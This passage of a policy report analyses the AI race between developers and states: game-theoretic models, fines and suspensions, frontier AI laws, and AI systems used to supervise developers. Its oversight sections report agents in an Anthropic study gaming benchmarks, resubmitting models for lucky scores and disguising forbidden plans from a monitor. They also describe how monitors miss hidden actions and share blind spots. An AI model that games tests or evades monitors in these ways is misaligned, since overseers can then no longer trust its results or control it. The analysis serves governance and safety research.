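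A long race of a million steps reverses the problem. The prize is worth only a hundredth of a point per step, so developers care about income, and a conditional player has plenty of time to respond to an unsafe rival by being unsafe too. Under the model's payoffs, conditional safety spreads once *p* exceeds about 25%, even with no regulator. But two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones as long as *p* is below 50%. Between 25% and 50%, developers are therefore more careful than is good for their earnings, and Han and colleagues conclude that risk-taking needs encouragement. In The Conversation, the modellers distinguish AI "sprints", which need rules soonest, from "marathons", which rules can stifle.

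That conclusion is weak where a catastrophe is possible, because "social welfare" in the model is the developers' average earnings. Suppose each time a disaster wipes out a developer's earnings, the public also loses nine times that amount. The risk above which every developer should act safely then falls from 33% to 3.3% in the short race, and from 50% to 5% in the long one. Han and colleagues tested disasters that hit several parties, but those parties were all developers in the race.

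The long-race result also depends on the odd assumption that a conditional player facing an unsafe rival runs no risk of disaster, even though it cuts safety from the second round on. It runs no risk because the rival finishes first and only winners have disasters. If it ran the same risk as the rival it copies, conditional safety would spread only above 50%, and the excess of caution would disappear. The excess also shrinks and disappears in Han and colleagues' version with shared disasters. The result still supports an argument against applying frontier rules to low-risk products, where delay may well do more harm than the occasional failure.

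It is also unclear which kind of race frontier developers are in. They have kept their customers while months behind, which suggests a long one. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, concede that models of this kind mostly assume that the winner takes all, although open and proprietary systems coexist in practice. But developers act on what they believe, so a company that expects a permanent advantage from being first will treat the race as a short one, whatever its rivals think. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), an early draft of the 2019 model, warns that announcing that AGI is imminent could by itself speed up the race and reduce precautions.

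### Penalties that cost an offender its lead

In a short race, fines on current income have very little effect. An unsafe developer in the 100-step race finishes in about 67 rounds and earns about 160 points of income on the way. A regulator that confiscated all of that income would take the equivalent of 1.6% of the 10,000-point prize. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) found that taking away a round's earnings from offenders didn't change the outcome of short races.

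In this version of the model, safe developers can slow an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting its misconduct or refusing to work with it, but doing so also slows them somewhat. If the sanction stops the rival completely, safe behaviour has the advantage throughout the dilemma zone. Strong sanctions also suppress risk-taking where it would have been beneficial. Rewards that speed up safe developers avoid this problem but usually work less well. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards while the danger is unknown, and sanctions once it is known to be high, as with new aircraft and medical products.

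A regulator can apply the same idea by setting the penalty in time instead of money. If skipping the tests saves a developer two months and the regulator catches one offender in three, a suspension of training deters only if it lasts more than six months. Unlike a fixed fine, a suspension hurts more as being first becomes more valuable. It is useless if the regulator discovers the violation after the race is over.

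Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, tried to design a scheme that works even if the regulator doesn't know how dangerous a race is. Developers may promise each other to work safely. If one breaks the promise, its partner or an outside institution slows it down. A developer that refuses to promise faces no sanction, but committed developers won't hold back when competing against it. The paper reports good outcomes for every short race it considers. Once again, though, it assumes that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk, and a voluntary scheme isn't enough if a reckless developer endangers everybody.

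### Rules that put the duty in the wrong place

A rule can also lower safety if it binds the wrong company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that then adapts it, for example for hospitals. Each pays for the safety and performance it adds, and the cost rises with the square of the improvement. They share the revenue from the final product. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the general-purpose system, the final product or both.

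In the basic example, the two companies split the revenue equally. Without a rule, the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. The table shows what happens if the rule covers only the final product.

| Minimum safety of the final product | Safety after the developer's work | Final safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
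| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

A minimum of 0.4 makes the product less safe, even though the product already exceeds that level without the rule. The rule guarantees that the specialist will reach 0.4 even if the developer does nothing, so the developer stops investing in safety and the specialist does just enough to comply. This happens for any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5.

If the regulator requires 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the final product, safety doubles and each company's earnings rise from 0.375 to 0.4375. Each had wanted to invest more but couldn't trust the other to do its part. Laufer and colleagues prove that regulation can backfire in a broad class of such games, but never when it binds only the general-purpose developer.

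In the model, someone other than the frontier developer can add safety later. That assumption fits a chatbot's medical errors better than an agent that breaks out of its developer's servers during training, before any specialist has worked on it. Regulators have nobody downstream to regulate for such dangers, so the duty has to fall on the frontier developer anyway.

### The laws and the White House accord

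The main instruments differ in whom they bind and in what a breach costs.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Main duties | When | Largest sanction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Anyone who offers such a model in the EU, with stricter duties for the most capable | Test for serious risks and reduce them, secure the model, report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model |
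| California's SB 53 | Developers training above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety plan and follow it, report serious incidents | Since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | From January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations |
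| White House accord | Six companies that signed it | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, a board committee | Signed September 2026 | None |

Illinois has also adopted a frontier AI law, SB 315. State laws have a wide reach because most of the leading American developers are based in California.

By the deterrence inequality, the state fines are tiny. A $1 million fine equals about 17 hours of revenue for a developer with $500 million a year, the smallest size subject to California's full duties, and far less for the leading developers. The EU's maximum fine equals about 11 days of revenue for a developer of any size. The EU can also take a model off the market, which is a stronger threat because the offender loses time and customers. But the EU's rules apply when a developer puts a model on the market, so they mostly don't cover systems that a company uses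 only internally. California at least requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use.

California's law resembles the commitments in Han and colleagues' 2021 model, because each developer writes its own plan and pays a fine for breaking it. A developer can change its plan if it publishes its reasons. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

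The accord has even less force. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it imposes no penalties, names no agency to supervise compliance and doesn't specify what the auditors must test. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the signatories later agreed to hire an auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. An auditor makes violations more likely to be detected, but without penalties this deters only a company that fears embarrassment. The accord followed a June scheme, also voluntary, under which the government examines frontier models before release, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) explains.

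None of these instruments limits how fast a developer may advance. They reduce the advantage of hiding an accident or ignoring one's own safety plan, but a developer that follows its plan can still race.

The state laws may not last in their present form. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the opposing view that a president has no authority to abolish them. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill much like California's law, and the bill died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Developers have less reason to spend money complying with a law they expect to disappear.

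The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would cover developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The version introduced in July would have barred states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, which make up most of the state laws. In November the Democrats won majorities in both chambers, and Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Trahan may go ahead without her Republican co-sponsor, but if President Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two thirds of each chamber, including about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

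### Losing the lead to a foreign rival

A national rule doesn't bind developers abroad, so it may let them take the lead. The risk depends on how long the rule delays domestic developers compared with their current lead, which most estimates put at four to eight months. Publishing a plan and reporting accidents takes staff time, but either seems unlikely to delay a developer by more than a few days. Astral Codex Ten's estimate of the delay from safety advocates' concrete demands was also small, at 1–2% of the race. The objection is therefore weak against the laws now in force.

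The objection that rivals will catch up is much stronger against a law that slows development itself. Amodei wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research, which would total 12 to 18 months over six generations of models. If each new model doubles the speed of research, a developer that keeps working with the old one loses half of that time, or six to nine months. That is about the whole American lead if Chinese developers kept their pace, but they would probably slow somewhat because they learn partly from American models. A rule that delays only the public release gives up less of the lead, since the developer can keep working while its rivals have no new model to copy. But it doesn't restrict the internal use of dangerous systems.

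Some national rules also apply to foreign companies. A Chinese or American developer that wants European customers has to follow the EU's rules, as its European competitors do. But control over market access gives the EU no control over a state project, or over an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

A government can also protect its lead by restricting rivals' access to chips, rather than by sparing its own developers from regulation. Lau and colleagues report that, according to licensing records a House committee chair released in November, the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted its H200 shipments to China. In November the department also moved against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in other countries. If compute accounts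 for much of the American lead, decisions like these probably affect it more than a duty to report accidents does.

### Protecting incumbents

Large companies can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over more revenue than start-ups can. Han and colleagues mention the risk that heavy regulation leaves a few big firms in control of the market. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argues that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small firms. But his example, which Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, concerned online age checks.

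Laws on frontier AI mostly avoid burdening small companies by using thresholds. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model doesn't train anything above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and a company that can afford to do so is not a small business in any ordinary sense. The industry's behaviour also doesn't suggest that big companies see such rules mainly as protection from competition. The trade group CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law this year and, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), was not among the groups the FRONTIER Act's sponsor quoted in support of the bill.

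The thresholds will need revision as training becomes more efficient, because developers will be able to build dangerous systems with less compute. A lower threshold would cover smaller companies, and if they then gave up, customers would have less choice. Their exit could increase or reduce safety, since in some of the economists' models a race with fewer developers is less dangerous. Rules for specialists are harder to defend, because they burden smaller firms and, as Laufer and colleagues show, can reduce safety if they are weak.

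### Antitrust law

Developers could try to avoid the problem by agreeing among themselves to slow down. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and courts usually condemn a plain agreement to limit output without weighing its benefits. A pact between OpenAI and Anthropic to train fewer models would look a lot like such an agreement, and good intentions may not make it legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding as a way to prevent unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that competitors can't justify such a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

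This antitrust objection applies to private agreements and strengthens the case for a law. Companies that slow down because a statute requires it haven't agreed on anything, and they can legally lobby for the statute together. A company can also pause on its own, as several did in 2026. Joint work on testing standards is usually acceptable too, as long as it doesn't become a way to fix prices or exclude a rival. The accord's signatories have promised to meet regularly for such work, but the accord is voluntary and gives them no immunity if they agree on a pace of development.

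Congress could grant that immunity. The Defense Production Act already gives companies an antitrust defence for certain agreements that the government has approved and supervises. Some supervision would be necessary here too, because companies that slow down together may also find it easier to keep prices high. An exemption could cover agreements on testing and the pace of training, leave agreements on prices and customers subject to ordinary antitrust law, and require an official to attend the companies' negotiations.

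## Using AI systems to supervise AI developers

A fine deters only if the regulator is likely to catch the offender, and most regulators are short of staff. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* points out that companies commonly file inaccurate or outdated data under disclosure rules, and that many agencies lack the resources to hold them to account. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) argues that manual compliance can't keep up with the scale of modern AI systems or the pace at which they change, so software will have to do most compliance work. If AI systems can take over part of supervision, a regulator could catch more breaches, and developers would spend less time on tests.

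### Five jobs

| Job | What goes in | What comes out | Who decides | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading compliance records | Safety plans, internal logs, public statements | A list of gaps and contradictions | Regulator or auditor | Companies use AI for their own compliance work; the regulator's version is mostly a proposal |
| Running and grading evaluations | A model, test tasks, scoring rules | Scores and transcripts | Usually the developer | In use |
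| Sorting incident reports | Reports from developers and users | A ranked list, grouped by cause | The official who opens investigations | Proposal |
| Forecasting | Data on earlier models and training plans | Probabilities | Officials who set thresholds and deadlines | Proposal |
| Negotiating | Each party's private aims and limits | Draft agreements | The parties | Early experiments |

*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from the research group Forethought, describes how a regulator might check compliance records. An organisation would regularly copy its internal records into a sealed computer system that nobody can browse. AI systems would compare the records with what the organisation has published and investigate any mismatch. People would see only the serious cases, and the organisation could respond with more data. Under California's law, such a system could compare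 a developer's safety plan with its training logs and flag a model if the developer had skipped a promised test.

Forethought thinks current models can do the core of this work decently if the developer keeps honest records. But a developer that could lose months to a suspension has a reason to edit its logs, and its own excellent AI systems could help it do so. Some failures also leave no record. One of the flaws that METR and Redwood Research found at OpenAI would have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitor, so an AI supervisor that saw only the monitor's records would have found nothing wrong.

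Developers can use AI to comply, too. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, also from the Institute for Law & AI, predicts that AI agents will run safety tests, watch for security breaches, write the required reports, train staff and correspond with the regulator. But agents can't guard a data centre or replace human testers where a rule requires them. They also can't shorten waiting periods, such as the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants developers to wait.

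AI systems already run many evaluations. In automated red-teaming, one model tries to make another misbehave. Petri, an open-source tool, simulates hostile multi-turn conversations to test whether a model deceives people or seeks power. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) uses three kinds of scorer: fixed rules, a language model that grades free-form answers, and a check of the whole transcript. Fixed rules are the easiest to verify, but they only work where a correct answer is easy to recognise.

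Sorting incident reports would save officials the most reading. Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 reports a year, of which 10 are serious, and can investigate 60. If it picks 60 at random, it finds 0.6 serious ones on average. An AI system that flagged 90% of serious reports and 5% of the others (illustrative rates) would select about 59, nine of them serious. Officials would still have to read a random sample of the discarded reports, or they would never learn about the tenth. The system could also detect that three developers had each reported a minor failure of the same monitoring tool, which an official reading one company's file would miss.

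Forecasts could help before anything has gone wrong. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) suggests that a trusted system with a strong record could bring different parties' expectations closer together. This could help a lot, because in the games at the start of this report, both players raced if even one underestimated the danger. Chen and colleagues propose a narrower tool, trained on past generations of models to predict which failures the next generation will show. Officials could use its predictions to decide which tests to require before training starts.

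A forecaster can build a track record on benchmark scores, which come out every few weeks, but not on catastrophes that have never happened. Predicting how developers will react to a new rule is also risky, given how easily a change of prompt altered the language models' behavior in Pham and colleagues' races.

In Forethought's design for negotiation, each party explains its aims to an AI delegate. The delegates share confidential information with a neutral AI mediator, which looks for a deal that every party would accept. For example, one developer might tell the mediator that it wants both developers to observe a 90-day testing period, while the other wants 60 days. The mediator proposes the shorter period, and the second developer never learns that the first would have accepted 90 days. If the mediator always proposes the shorter period, neither developer gains by lying. But if the first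 developer offers to pay for a longer period, the second has a reason to exaggerate what the delay costs. According to Forethought, a mediator can't rule out such incentives without giving up many good deals.

The closest thing to a working example is the Habermas Machine, an experimental system from 2024 that drafts statements a group can agree on. Forethought says the system was useful to participants, and suggests the office thermostat as one possible subject for a first trial. But it says the security needed for high-stakes negotiations doesn't exist yet.

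### Rules that wait for the tools

*Automated Compliance* proposes that some rules should take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work. It calls this condition an automatability trigger. Its example is a law against the unauthorised export of models that make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. The law would apply one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that a suitable screening tool existed. The tool would have to tell which models the law covers, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1% each, and cost no more than $10,000 per model. (All of these numbers are placeholders.)

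The advantage is that small companies wouldn't have to pay for the expert evaluations that only large ones can afford today. Because of the trigger, anyone who builds the tool can also expect customers. But the law would bind some of the companies best able to build the tool, and they may prefer that it never works well enough.

The error rates are also hard to prove. To be 95% confident that a tool misses at most 1% of dangerous models, an agency would have to test it on about 300 models known to be dangerous and see no misses. If only the most advanced models have the capability, there will be far fewer than 300 of them, so the Secretary would have to guess the error rate or the law would never take effect. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* also concedes that the danger may arrive before the tool does. An automatability trigger therefore suits a reporting duty, where a year's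 delay does limited harm, much better than it suits a rule against engineered pandemics.

*Automated Compliance* also suggests rewarding companies that use an approved tool properly. They might face fewer inspections, or courts might presume that they complied unless someone proved otherwise. A company that fed the tool misleading data would lose this protection. Such a reward would encourage developers to adopt approved tools, but also to all use the same few, with the same blind spots.

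### What faster oversight would change in the race

Faster testing makes cheating less profitable, so it can do more to deter cheating than better investigation. In the earlier example, a developer gained $400 million by skipping two months of tests while its rival did them, and a fine of $1 billion deterred it only if the regulator caught more than 40% of offenders. Suppose AI systems cut the tests to one week and the gain from skipping them shrinks in proportion. Skipping is then worth about $46 million, and a 5% chance of detection is enough to deter it. A developer that expects its rival to cheat would lose $600 million by complying with the longer tests, but with the shorter tests, a 7% chance of being caught is enough to deter it too.

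Fudenberg and Koh's model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives a similar result for the pace of the whole frontier. If AI-assisted oversight raises *g*, the speed of safety, from 0.5 to 0.6 in the earlier example, the two cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.4 and 0.8. The hazard of 0.9 is then above both, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

The change comes from firms with a long lead. If such a firm is on the safety threshold and its rival races behind it, racing is worth 0.345 to the leader. Pacing in the same position was worth 0.333 at the old speed of safety, so the leader raced. At the new speed it is worth 0.357, and the leader paces whatever its rival does. Two firms that are already pacing together also have less reason to cheat, because at a *g* of 0.6 cheating leaves a firm no better off even if it is never detected.

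All this assumes that each firm can see what the other is doing. If one firm slows down while its rival races, the frontier keeps moving at the same speed, so the danger falls only if the rival notices and slows down too. With these numbers, a rival that takes more than about 0.15 units of time to notice is by then so far above the safety threshold that it would rather keep racing than wait for safety to catch up. Mutual racing then remains an equilibrium, even with faster oversight.

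AI also speeds up the developers. The cutoffs depend on the difference between the top speed of development and the speed of safety. Fudenberg and Koh set the top speed of development at 1. In the table, both speeds vary while the hazard stays at 0.9.

| Top speed of development | Speed of safety | Difference | Equilibria when progress is visible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Racing and pacing |
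| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Pacing, but not permanent racing |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

The third row is the worrying one, since METR found that Anthropic's models were already improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If development becomes twice as fast but oversight only a fifth faster, the firms can no longer sustain joint pacing. Racing earns them more but exposes everyone to a danger that pacing would have avoided. Safety would have to advance at more than 1.1, over twice its original speed, to make pacing possible again. Whether AI progress helps therefore depends on how much of it goes into supervision.

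Forethought makes the related argument that, when progress is rapid, developing a protective capability even slightly faster could make it available before the danger it is meant to contain. A single developer or foundation can also fund a supervision tool, whereas delaying a dangerous capability may require everyone's consent.

AI could also shorten the detection lag. In one of Forethought's sketches, two organisations jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it will answer. The auditor reads all of the first organisation's data, asks for anything that seems to be missing, and tells both organisations its conclusions and whether anyone tried to mislead it. The data are then deleted from its servers. Such an auditor could have told OpenAI's rivals on October 1 that training had resumed, 22 days before they learned it from an announcement, without revealing what OpenAI was training.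 Forethought considers this one of the harder technologies on its list, because the auditor must be extremely reliable and both sides must trust the hardware it runs on.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

How much AI can speed up safety work is partly an empirical question. Anthropic has published the most detailed measurements, and it has an interest in a favourable answer. In *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), an AI agent reduced failures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) with little human help. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one.

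Chen and colleagues' study, published in August 2026, is broader. It covers ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same steps:

1. An agent reads a shared survey of the literature and the other agents' results, then chooses a method.
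2. It describes the method in a short paper before it has seen any results, so that it can't invent a justification afterwards.
3. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, reads the code. It rejects methods that use test data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trains a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks and disqualifies it if its general abilities have clearly declined.

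The score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closes. The best method for each of the ten failures closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, and also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they did better than the untrained models in almost all the Petri conversations.

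The agents' lead over human researchers is smaller than the headline figures suggest. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. But the human figure is the average of six researchers' proposals, and the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The 28 people in the study had up to eight hours to devise a method and could not revise it after a test, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues say that this is not a direct comparison, and prefer to read it as a case for letting agents find promising methods that people then refine.

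The cost difference is harder to dismiss. An agent costs about $4 an hour in API fees, and the human researchers received $150. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

Anthropic also tried the set-up that matters most for future oversight, in which a weaker model helps to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. It closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for scores on Petri, which had served as an independent test in the main experiments, so the result is weaker evidence of how the stronger model would behave in situations that Petri doesn't cover.

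Someone had already defined all ten failures and learned to measure them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of alignment research consists of fuzzy questions, where human approval doesn't establish that an answer is correct. An automated researcher may make systematic mistakes on these questions that nobody will notice. If half of safety work is measurable and becomes ten times as fast while the other half doesn't speed up, the whole becomes only 1.8 times as fast. Chen and colleagues expect something similar as models improve, because some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and no one can test hundreds of fixes for those in a weekend.

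So the study supports a higher *g* for known failures, but much less strongly for failures nobody has described yet, and those may be what makes a new frontier model dangerous.

### Supervisors made by the companies they supervise

In Chen and colleagues' study, Opus 4.8 was the researcher, the monitor that approved the research, and the judge that confirmed suspected cheating. As the judge, it confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, an agent built training data to imitate a benchmark, and in eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor. Some attempts involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard.

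The 2.4% figure includes only the cases the monitor caught. If it missed as many as it found, the true rate would be about 5%. The agents were easy to catch because they often stated their intentions in their written reasoning, and Anthropic warns that future models may not do so. A model that tended to protect copies of itself would be a bad judge of them, and a developer could train a monitor, on purpose or by accident, to overlook inconvenient behavior.

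One remedy is to use a monitor from another developer. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it gives a rival's product access to trade secrets, and the rival has its own reasons to find fault. A regulator could avoid both problems by running an open-weight model on its own computers, although that model would be months behind the system it supervises.

The regulator can test any monitoring model by planting violations. An auditor hides, say, 60 breaches in a developer's records and counts how many the monitor finds. If the monitor finds all 60, the auditor can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 5% of breaches of that kind. Researchers in the field of AI control already run similar tests of monitoring methods, using models that play the part of a saboteur. Such tests provide better evidence than a developer's assurance, but a real saboteur may use tricks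 that the testers did not think of.

### Errors that models share

Several monitors are much better than one only if they make different mistakes. If three monitors each miss 10% of breaches independently, all three will miss only one breach in a thousand. But if 8% of breaches are of a kind that no current model recognises, a hundred monitors will still miss them, and the monitors' agreement will make everyone more confident that no breach occurred.

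Developers train their models on much of the same text and often use similar methods, so some overlap is likely. Among Chen and colleagues' agents, which all ran on one model, 98% of the methods proposed for sycophancy and 95% of those for power seeking used the same basic technique. The agents could read each other's results, which partly explains this, and converging on a good method isn't an error. Still, five copies of one model would probably give a regulator something closer to one opinion than to five independent ones.

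Chen and colleagues forced more variety by accepting only methods that a language model rated as novel. The winning methods became more unusual and scored at least as well on the benchmarks. On Petri, the novel method did much better for power seeking and worse for sycophancy. These were only two runs, so they are weak evidence on whether variety makes supervision safer.

A regulator can test several AI monitors on the same planted breaches and count how often they miss the same ones. It should choose the combination with the fewest shared misses, even if a monitor left out performs better on its own. It should also test human inspectors, who may be slower and less accurate on average but catch breaches that every model misses.

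### Tests that stop measuring safety

Once a test decides whether a developer may release a model, the developer has a reason to train for the test. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, agents that optimised a single benchmark did not produce a method that worked more generally. To prevent this, the experiments used a hidden benchmark and required agents to improve on several benchmarks at once. The results on all ten failures suggest that these measures largely worked.

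A developer that may resubmit as often as it likes can also pass a test by luck when it should fail. If 150 equally good models take a test whose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of three points, the best score will on average be about eight points above their true level. The regulator can limit the number of submissions and then retest the best-scoring model once on new questions, ignoring the earlier scores. Private tests have already proved useful in government evaluations. DeepSeek's model fell much further behind GPT-5.5 on CAISI's private software test than on a public set of questions.

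Neither precaution helps if a model recognises that it is being tested. In their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model more aware of evaluations, which at least avoids making the problem worse. *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests using automated researchers to find better ways of evaluating models, including ways to detect scheming. This is sensible as long as someone can tell whether the new evaluations are right, since they could be unreliable too.

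### Developers with better tools

A developer can use its newest model months before anyone outside can. If a regulator's monitor runs on last year's model, the developer may be able to fool it easily.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting AI systems while they are in use. For 15 of them, at least one major provider already runs the underlying technology, but they are ready only if the company operating the system cooperates and its users have limited skill. Ansari rates none of the 20 as adequate against a highly capable state that operates the system itself. Anyone who can fine-tune a model (train it further) can remove the restrictions built into it, although controls on the platform that runs it may survive. The ratings are mainly one researcher's judgement. A second rater checked seven, agreed exactly on five and was one step more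 pessimistic on the other two.

So "in use" in the table of jobs means that a tool works when the supervised company wants it to. A regulator that expects resistance also needs powers such as the right to inspect the company's computers and to penalize it for refusing.

Access to restricted models is probably a bigger obstacle than money. At $4 an hour, $1 million pays for 250,000 hours of an agent's work (not counting the chips for its experiments), compared with fewer than 7,000 hours of the human researchers' work. *Automated Compliance* recommends giving companies that build compliance tools early access to restricted models, and the same argument applies to regulators. METR's six-person team at Anthropic already has some of this access, but that is a small trial.

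A cautious developer in the lead could also lend its own systems to the monitors. These systems might help a regulator look for dangerous projects elsewhere, or find security holes before a less careful developer's agents do. Several developers could agree to let each run its own AI inspector inside the others, which could report only signs of danger. This is a reason for developers that show restraint to stay at the frontier, because one that leaves will soon have no systems worth lending.

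Supervising AI developers with a system borrowed from one of them works only if that system is safe, and the lender is the party most inclined to believe that it is. Borrowing also makes the regulator dependent on a developer it supervises. The regulator would need independent tests of the borrowed system, a second system from another source, and the ability to carry on if the lender withdrew its help. No one has yet tried this arrangement on any scale.

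### Coordination against everyone else

An AI mediator that helps two developers agree on a testing period could also help them agree on prices. Forethought lists coups, criminal networks and collusion between AI companies among the possible abuses of coordination technology. Confidentiality increases the danger because cartel investigators ordinarily look for emails and witnesses, and a mediator that deletes its data afterwards leaves them neither.

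Tools that make promises binding can also make threats binding. When the race between developers resembles a game of chicken, a developer gains by appearing unable to stop. If it could hand the decision to an AI system that nobody can overrule, its threat to keep racing would become credible, and its rivals would have a reason to do the same first. Forethought warns that commitment tools could set off a race to extort others in this way.

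If Congress exempted agreements on testing and pace from antitrust law, it could require the mediator to keep a sealed record that the antitrust authority may open. The record would have to include what each delegate told the mediator in private, since a harmless agreement about testing could conceal a side deal. The mediator could also refuse to discuss anything outside the exemption, such as prices or customers. An official could then supervise many more negotiations than one person could attend.

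Nobody has shown that these safeguards work in a negotiation between AI developers, and Forethought itself considers it an open question which versions of the technology do more good than harm. A regulator could begin with a simulated market in which AI delegates bargain over a testing period and have an easy opportunity to fix prices at the same time. The regulator would then check whether the delegates fixed prices and whether the record showed it.

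## Whether rival states gain from slowing down together

A government can punish developers in its own country who break its rules, and AI may help it catch them. Nobody can punish the United States or China in the same way, so the two will slow down together only if each expects to gain by it. Supporters of keeping the American lead think the United States would lose from a joint slowdown, while their critics think racing could harm even the winner more than winning would help it.

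### The case for keeping the lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) will bring "a decisive economic and military advantage". He fears it could make totalitarian rule permanent, and writes that "the free world's very survival" is at stake in the race.

*Against racing to AGI* rejects the view that countries should race to build AGI, and sets out four assumptions behind it: someone can build AGI soon, whoever alone controls it can dominate everyone else, a country's security depends on who that is, and a rival is already racing or soon will be. If all four are true, a country that slows down risks its independence and gets little safety in return, because the rival builds the dangerous system anyway.

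The Trump administration shares much of this view. Its AI plan calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the AI race. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports.

Supporters of racing don't expect a treaty to help. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), Aschenbrenner and other critics object that each state would have reason to break a mutual pause even if both were better off keeping it. The objection has force if the first superintelligence is decisive, since a few months of secret work could settle the race before anyone responded. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, points to Alibaba as evidence that China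 won't stop. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan to build superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

Aschenbrenner also argues for racing on safety grounds. With a "healthy lead", he writes, the United States could "cash in" part of it to do extra work on alignment at the critical moment. It could then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. His plan is a version of the surgical pause, with a treaty made after the United States wins the race rather than before.

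### How racing could defeat its purpose

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three ways a race could go wrong for a country that starts one: the country could lose, the race could lead to a war, or people could lose control of the AI systems, whichever country built them.

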